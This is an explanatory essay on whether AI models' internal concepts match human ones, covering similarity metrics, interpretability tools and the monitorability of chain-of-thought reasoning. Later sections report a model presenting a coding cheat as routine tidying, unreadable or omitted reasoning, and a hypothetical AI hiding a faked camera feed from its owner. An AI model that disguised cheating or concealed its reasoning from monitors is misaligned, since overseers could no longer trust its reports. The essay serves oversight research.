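Shi and colleagues doubt that comparing minimum spanning trees, a global measure, adds much to comparing nearest neighbours, a local one. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and in the models they studied, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared.

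They also question the correction for chance. The threshold comes from the pair of layers most prone to chance similarity, which may not be the pair that gave the uncorrected score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.44 and 0.33, so the larger model looks less similar even though its uncorrected score is higher. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. The correction did not reverse the trend when Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each network.

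This reply appeared only in October 2026, and it leaves open whether models converge globally. Agreement about broad neighbourhoods has held up under every correction so far, so an overseer could reasonably expect two strong models to sort ordinary things into similar groups.

### Agreement before learning and disagreement after it

Even genuine similarity may have little to do with what a model has learned. In May 2026, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families as they worked on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The main comparison used 14 models, and two larger ones served as a check. These were some of the CKA scores:

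| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 0.864 |
| The same networks after training | 0.612 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Problems most models failed | 0.897 |
| Problems most models solved | 0.830 |

The untrained networks, which had random weights and could not answer anything, were more alike than the trained ones. Their neighbour overlap was also higher (0.592 against 0.435), so the width of the networks can't be the whole explanation. Networks of similar design will respond similarly to texts that share many words, even before training. Training may replace some of this shallow similarity with something more useful that differs between models. A high score therefore does not by itself show that two models have learned the same things.

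Usama and Chang place the "decision" at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The models' representations were similar before this layer and very different after it. They conclude that models share a way of reading the question but not a way of reasoning about it. They may be right, but the late layers also prepare the next word for output, so models with different vocabularies would have to differ there even if they reasoned in the same way.

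The comparison by difficulty is surprising, since the Platonic hypothesis would predict the most agreement where models represent the world well. Mathematics was the exception, with models more alike on the easy problems (0.89) than on the hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang guess that this is because few methods give the right answer to a sum, but they say the explanation still needs testing.

The study also looked for information that the models share but might not use. A classifier trained to predict from one model's internal activity whether that model answered correctly was right 66% of the time on another model, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a looser version of the test. Such a small effect isn't surprising when the signal is so weak,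 and this part of the study is less informative than the comparison of early and late layers.

### Comparing models with human judgements

Psychologists often compare models with people using an *odd-one-out* task. A person sees pictures of a hammer, a rabbit and a mouse, and picks the one that belongs least. Picking the hammer implies that the rabbit and the mouse are the most similar pair. For a network, researchers find the two pictures with the closest representations and count the third as its choice. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. Because people disagree with one another, even a perfect model could match them only about two thirds of the time.

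Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues gave this test to many vision networks in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2023). A network's size and design made almost no difference to how well it matched people. Its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals in a fairly human way, but not objects connected with sport or royalty.

The larger vision networks were becoming more like one another without becoming much more like people, which is a problem for the hope that scale alone will bring models closer to us. But the same study found that a linear transformation, fitted to one set of human judgements, made the networks match people considerably better on other sets. The networks seem to have contained much of the information behind the human judgements but weighted it differently, so the mismatch, though real, may have been fairly simple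 to translate.

In 2025, Florian Mahner, Muttenthaler and others described a way to identify differences that a single score doesn't reveal. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, they used the same method to extract a small set of dimensions from human choices and another from an image classifier's choices, so that they could compare the two sets directly. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a tool, while the network's were mostly about appearance, such as colour, shape and texture.

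Some of the network's dimensions seemed easy to label, but on closer comparison they differed substantially from the human dimensions they resembled. Hewitt and colleagues warned about this problem with the "sentiment neuron". The classifier in Mahner's study, VGG-16, dates from 2014 and learned only to label photographs, so the balance between appearance and meaning may be different in current models.

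Models that learn from text seem to do better. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Changde Du and colleagues, 2025) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 everyday objects from language models, some of which could also process images. The choices yielded 66 dimensions that people could mostly interpret and that grouped objects much as human choices do. However, the study got these choices by asking the models questions, and ARC's human simulator would do extremely well on such a test.

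Developers can also train a vision model to represent things more as people do. People know that a poodle is a dog, an animal and a living thing. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models often represent some of these groupings poorly. They trained one model to imitate human judgements, then used it to adjust several others. The adjusted models matched people better and also performed better on a range of ordinary visual tasks.

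These studies use things that have names and that volunteers can recognise in a second or two. A network could match every human judgement about rabbits and hammers and still have many concepts that people lack, because the test contains nothing that would reveal them.

### Comparing models with brains

Researchers can also compare a model with the brain of someone who reads or hears the same text. Usually, volunteers listen to a story in a scanner that records activity across the brain, and the researchers record a language model's internal activity as it processes the same story. They fit a linear formula on part of the story to predict the brain activity from the model's activity, then test the formula on the rest. The correlation between the predicted and actual brain activity is the model's *brain score*.

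*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies from 2023 to 2025, 22 of which used this method. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. In one, by Antonello and others, the score rose with the logarithm of the model's size, so each tenfold increase in size raised it by roughly the same amount.

Lin and others suspected that larger models had an unfair advantage, because a formula with more numbers can fit the data more easily. They compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design to measure how much training added, and the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and others found that a model trained on 100 million words, an amount chosen to be realistic for human development, scored nearly as well as models trained on billions.

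López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence as a whole supports the Platonic hypothesis, though they accept that neither size nor skill at prediction fully explains the brain scores. Their conclusion seems generous to the hypothesis, because if a modest amount of text brings a model almost as close to the brain as it will get, the large gains in ability beyond that point have come from something the scores don't measure.

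A brain score also measures only how much of the brain's activity a formula can predict from the model's activity, not the reverse. A model might contain everything the brain represents about a story, along with a thousand concepts that no person has. The extra concepts would not lower the score, because the formula could leave them out.

The clearest evidence that models can move away from biology comes from vision. For about a decade, neuroscientists had found that networks that recognised objects more accurately were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the part of a monkey's brain most involved in recognising objects. But in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Drew Linsley and colleagues found in three separate experiments that as networks became more accurate on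 ImageNet, they became worse at predicting these neurons.

Linsley and colleagues used recordings that showed which parts of a picture the neurons responded to. The networks relied on different visual features from the neurons, and the difference was larger in the more accurate networks. A rise in similarity followed by a fall fits Olah's curve, although he was describing how easily people can interpret a network, not how well it predicts a monkey's neurons.

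The fall was avoidable. When the researchers added a training objective that rewarded networks for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, the networks became better models of the neurons without losing accuracy. Evidently there was more than one good solution, and ordinary training for accuracy had been producing the less biological ones. This counts against the idea that performance alone forces all capable minds towards one representation, at least at the level of accuracy these networks had reached.

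The result also shows why agreement among models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Strong vision networks can become more alike, as Huh and colleagues found, in the same years that the most accurate ones become less like a primate brain. An overseer who compared two AI assistants' concepts would find them reassuringly consistent whether or not they matched people's.

### What a similarity score leaves open

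Two representations can have a low similarity score and still be easy to translate into each other. If one network gives an object's size ten times as much weight as its colour, and another does the reverse, an object's nearest neighbours will often differ between the two, but anyone who knew the weights could convert one representation into the other with simple arithmetic. The linear transformation that brought vision networks closer to human judgements did something similar. A low score is therefore a reason to look for a translation, and only a long, unsuccessful search would suggest that the concepts are alien.

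High similarity can be just as misleading. Suppose the owner of the SmartVault sorts a thousand plans by whether the diamond stays safe, and the predictor sorts them by how much power the motors use. If all the safe plans use little power and all the unsafe ones use a lot, the two will agree about which plans are alike, and their neighbour overlap could be very high. But they would disagree about a new plan that steals the diamond using little power.

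Philosophers call a version of this the *disjunction problem*, a term that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes from Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state of someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and never be mistaken. The correlation between the state and the animals is the same on both readings, so we can't tell from the correlation which one is right.

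Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores have the same weakness, since they compare patterns of activity without establishing what those patterns represent. In the SmartVault example, two networks whose features tracked anything that looks like a diamond on camera would match perfectly, but both would represent the glass copy as a diamond.

Shared neighbourhoods also don't show that a model's reasons can be put into human words, because two systems can group cases identically for different reasons. For example, two doctors may sort patients into exactly the same groups, one by the blood test and the other by the referring hospital. The difference matters when an assistant recommends a plan, because the overseer wants to know which facts led to the recommendation and whether it would change if they were different. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a representation does inside the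 network by finding the later parts that use it and working out how they contribute to the model's success or failure at a task.

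## What has been found inside trained models, and does more training make it harder to read?

In at least one small network, researchers have followed the representations from the input to the answer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network to add whole numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 100 plus 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network learned its own method of adding, which few people would think of but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow.

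### Adding on a circle

The network represents each number as an angle. It does this at five different frequencies, and at one of them each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn. The number 100 is therefore 1,400/113 turns, which leaves 44/113 of a turn after the whole turns, or about 140.2°. The number 50 ends up at about 70.1°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using a standard identity:

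cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 100 and 50, this gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) ≈ −0.864, which is the cosine of 210.3°. A matching identity gives the sine. The angle for 37 is also 210.3°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and this one. The right answer, 37, scores 1. But 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to almost one full turn. The other four frequencies, with steps of 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn, together separate the two answers. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

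Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, a standard way to break a pattern down into waves. They traced the waves through each part of the network and showed that a formula based on the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs. With those frequencies removed, the network did no better than guessing, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The network had roughly 200,000 weights and a single task, and it still took a lot of work to explain, so nobody could explain a large language model this thoroughly by hand.

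The explanation also depended on choosing the right mathematical tool. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number had seemed much harder to understand, because a Fourier transform showed them using every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had used a transform suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5, the same result as 2 × 6 = 12 modulo 7. Someone who saw only the earlier analysis might have thought the network used an alien method.

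Researchers could find both methods and describe them in a few lines. But these tasks have exact answers and come from a branch of mathematics that people already understood well. Even for these tasks, one explanation may not cover every network, since earlier work cited in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different way of adding.

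### Splitting activity into features

For language models, researchers need tools that find features automatically. The best known is the *sparse autoencoder*. At each word, a model's activity is a list of thousands of numbers. The autoencoder has a much longer list of directions, each a candidate feature, and it learns to rebuild the activity by adding together only a few of them. When a model reads "a 12% fee", for example, the autoencoder might use one direction that is active for percentage signs, another for legal language, and a third whose meaning nobody recognises.

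To label a feature, researchers read texts that activate it and write a description, or ask a language model to write one. They can then test whether the description distinguishes other texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on features from Pythia 160M, a small language model, using 100 texts that activated each feature and 100 that didn't. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. The average was 0.72, with a quarter of the features below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. The description "adverbs indicating frequency" scored very well for one feature, while "punctuation marks" did no better than guessing for another.

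These scores can't be converted into a percentage of features that people understand without choosing a cutoff, and the percentage depends on that choice. A description can also score well and still miss what the feature does in the network.

Sparse autoencoders also leave out part of the activity. In 2024, OpenAI used one to rebuild some of GPT-4's activity and fed the result back into the model. GPT-4 then performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the part the autoencoder lost must have mattered to GPT-4's predictions.

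The features also vary from one run to the next. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoders' random starting values. They matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if their similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, a larger model. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

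Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a single run can miss concepts that people would easily recognise. The autoencoder's design also affects consistency, with an older kind giving more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features it really uses. So an overseer can't treat one autoencoder's list as the model's ontology.

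Evidence from autoencoders favours human concepts at every stage. The autoencoder picks out features that a few simple directions can express. The people and language models that label these features describe them in human terms, and researchers tend to publish the features they understand. A model's poorly labelled features could therefore include many concepts that humans lack.

But these unexplained features and activity could also contain no machine-only concepts. A feature may have a bad label because it mixes two familiar ideas, because it is active too rarely for anyone to see a pattern, or because the autoencoder split one concept into several. Some of the activity the autoencoder misses may be noise, or may have a form that a sum of directions can't capture. The multiplication network shows that a poor choice of tool can make an understandable method look strange.

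### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Researchers can also start from words and look for the activity that goes with them. Gurnee and colleagues did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For every word or part of a word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the model's activity would affect its chance of producing that word, immediately or later. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get one direction per word. *J-space* is their name for the activity that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can express.

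To test whether the model reasons with this activity, the researchers gave it a sentence to complete about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacements at random from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's first choice 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

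The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the model's activity. They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the word directions, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When the researchers held the J-space fixed, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect also passed through the J-space.

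The J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance in the model's overall activity. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's computation, or how many of its concepts, lie outside the J-space. Many of the features outside it seem to deal with grammar and bookkeeping. When the strongest parts of the J-space were suppressed, the model could still write fluently and recognise the sentiment of a text, but it failed nearly all questions that needed an intermediate step.

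Information outside the J-space can be familiar to people. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model text with line breaks at a fixed width and had it continue the text. The model broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered correctly. The model had been using the human concept of line length without having it ready to put into words.

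The method can't measure how many machine-only concepts lie outside the J-space, because every direction in that space belongs to a word or part of a word. Even "prompt injection", an ordinary term for hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, shows up as two separate words. Sometimes the most active words made no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether this was noise, a concept without a one-word name, or something meaningful that they failed to recognise.

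The finding is encouraging for overseeing deliberate reasoning, but less so for automatic behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its answer without saying why. "Fake", "injection" and "fraud" were among the most active words in its J-space, so an overseer with this tool could have seen that the model had detected the fabrication. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic through training and stop using the J-space, as the line-breaking did.

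### Models that describe activity in words

A tool that gives only single words can't show how those words relate. Activation Oracles, which answer questions about another model's activity, can reply in full sentences. Researchers insert the recorded activity at marked positions in a question and train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as which words came next in the original text (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activity contains from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

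*Natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente and others introduced, don't need a list of questions. One model, the verbaliser, turns a pattern of activity into an English description. A second, the reconstructor, recreates the activity from that description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the recreated activity as close as possible to the original, and score them by the share of the variance they recover. For example, if the activity has a variance of 100 and the average squared error is 30, the score is 0.7.

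This is close to the most popular idea in ARC's 2022 competition, and it faces the same objection, that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. In a natural language autoencoder, this can happen without any intent to hide information. Suppose the verbaliser consistently describes passages from Spanish novels as "a French novel from the 1870s". The reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for and recreate the activity accurately, but a person who reads the description will believe something false.

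Early evidence suggests this worry is realistic. Fraser-Taliente and others found that their verbalisers made false claims about the text the model was reading, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of these claims did not fall with more training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar result by Chalnev. His system's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right pattern of activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers that read the activity directly were better at sorting it into categories. Chalnev took the high score mainly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

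A verbaliser may also describe what a person would expect to find. This is easier because developers first train both models on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. A verbaliser could recover the topic of the text from the activity and then write a plausible summary. Other researchers have found that a model can pass existing tests of these tools with access to the conversation but not the activity. They also found that verbalisers often report facts stored in their own parameters rather than in the other model's.

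These are the same two possibilities as in the SmartVault. A verbaliser that translates the activity and one that guesses from the topic will give the same description whenever the model's thinking is what a person would expect. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where they know the activity contains something surprising. They can create such cases by training a model to have a hidden goal or by inserting a concept into its activity. But they can insert only concepts they already have, so this doesn't test how a verbaliser would handle a machine-only concept.

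### Tests of Olah's curve

Olah guessed that models become harder to read, then easier, then harder again as they get stronger. The person who drew the graph of this pattern has since asked people not to take it too seriously, in the discussion below *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. The guess was based on informal observations. For example, a model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer, but very hard to understand if it has one.

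The same comment suggests that weak models may be confusing for reasons other than a lack of capacity. They may have memorised quirks of small data sets. They may also store more features than they have units, so that the features overlap and single units look confusing. Such overlap could make a model hard to read even if all its concepts were familiar.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel, reports a large experiment on how well people can interpret nine vision models. Volunteers saw pictures that strongly activated a unit and pictures that hardly activated it, then had to say which of two new pictures would activate it more. Neither larger networks nor larger data sets made this easier. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and some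 seemed harder.

This result counts against the idea that vision models become easier to interpret as they approach human ability. It isn't good evidence that their concepts are becoming alien, because the experiment tested only single units. A newer model might represent familiar concepts with combinations of units, and the volunteers would still find each unit confusing.

Neel Nanda doubts that the dip in the curve exists for language models. He points out that small image models are hard to interpret, but one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. If he is right, language models may simply get harder to interpret as they grow. However, a small model does less, so there is less to explain. One commenter suggested measuring the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain, rather than the fraction. People might understand nearly everything a one-layer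 model does and still understand more abilities in total in a larger one.

Training a model for longer, as opposed to making it larger, can make it easier to explain. The modular addition network is a small example. It first memorised the sums in its training data, then gradually built the circular method, and finally discarded the memorised answers, which left a cleaner method.

The Claude results don't show a decline either. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps worked more often in the two larger models than in Haiku. The researchers also tested a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, telling it not to think about something while it copied a sentence. Both versions usually failed to keep the concept out of the J-space. Words such as "failure" appeared there in 93% of trials with the assistant and 17% with the earlier version. In this case, further training added activity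 that people can read. But the J-space consists of words, so the comparison couldn't have detected an increase in concepts that have no word.

### Reasoning text after reinforcement learning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read this *chain of thought*. Developers improve the reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching the right answer. This training doesn't require the text to stay clear unless developers also reward readability.

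In 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning without showing the model worked examples first, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. The company rewarded a later version for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "watchers", "disclaim" and "overshadow" in unusual ways. "Watchers" sometimes seemed to mean whoever might be checking the model's work.

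In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) studied 14 reasoning models. Most of them, apart from Claude, sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear answer. In one test, accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to continue from only the readable parts, which suggests the unreadable text was useful. But when Jose had models attempt the same question repeatedly, the less readable attempts were no more accurate, so some of the unreadable text may be a harmless by-product of training.

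OpenAI reported a different change in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said that the model's reasoning was less *monitorable* than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it revealed less about what the model was doing. OpenAI measured this by having a second model read the reasoning and answer questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score multiplies how often this monitor catches the behaviour when it is present by how often it correctly reports that it is absent. Rates of 80% and 90% would give a score of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

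According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, some of it empty or nearly so. In several tests, the gap between the models largely closed when their reasoning was equally long and fairly detailed, but in two it remained. In one of these, on health questions, the researchers' changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified the answers in a way that seemed unrelated to those changes. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a way of cheating as ordinary tidying of the code, while the older model more openly described it as getting around a restriction.

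Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. It has more control over what its reasoning looks like. This control grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in previous models. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but it is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or punish the content of the reasoning to any significant degree. It found no sign that Astra could hide useful reasoning inside unrelated text.

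There is an ontology mismatch only if an AI describes its plan fully and as clearly as possible, and a person still can't grasp the concept that makes it work. Odd wording and omitted reasoning also make an AI harder to oversee, but these are separate problems. Suppose the SmartVault's AI plans to let a thief fake the camera feed. If it writes "overshadow the watchers", it is using strange words for something the owner would understand at once. If it writes only "plan 7 is best", it has left out the fake feed.

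Researchers can partly separate these cases. If a reader can replace the odd words with ordinary ones and a model can continue from the new text just as well, the problem was the wording. If longer reasoning or a direct question brings out the missing step, the model had left out something it could express. Astra's scores improved at greater length, which suggests that omission explains much of its decline. None of OpenAI's tests was designed to find concepts that people lack.

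A model's unwritten reasoning can use familiar concepts. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. In successive layers, the J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49, in the order a person would calculate them. OpenAI is investigating ways to monitor internal activity as well as written reasoning. These methods could recover steps that a model doesn't write down, but only if they can translate the concepts those steps use.
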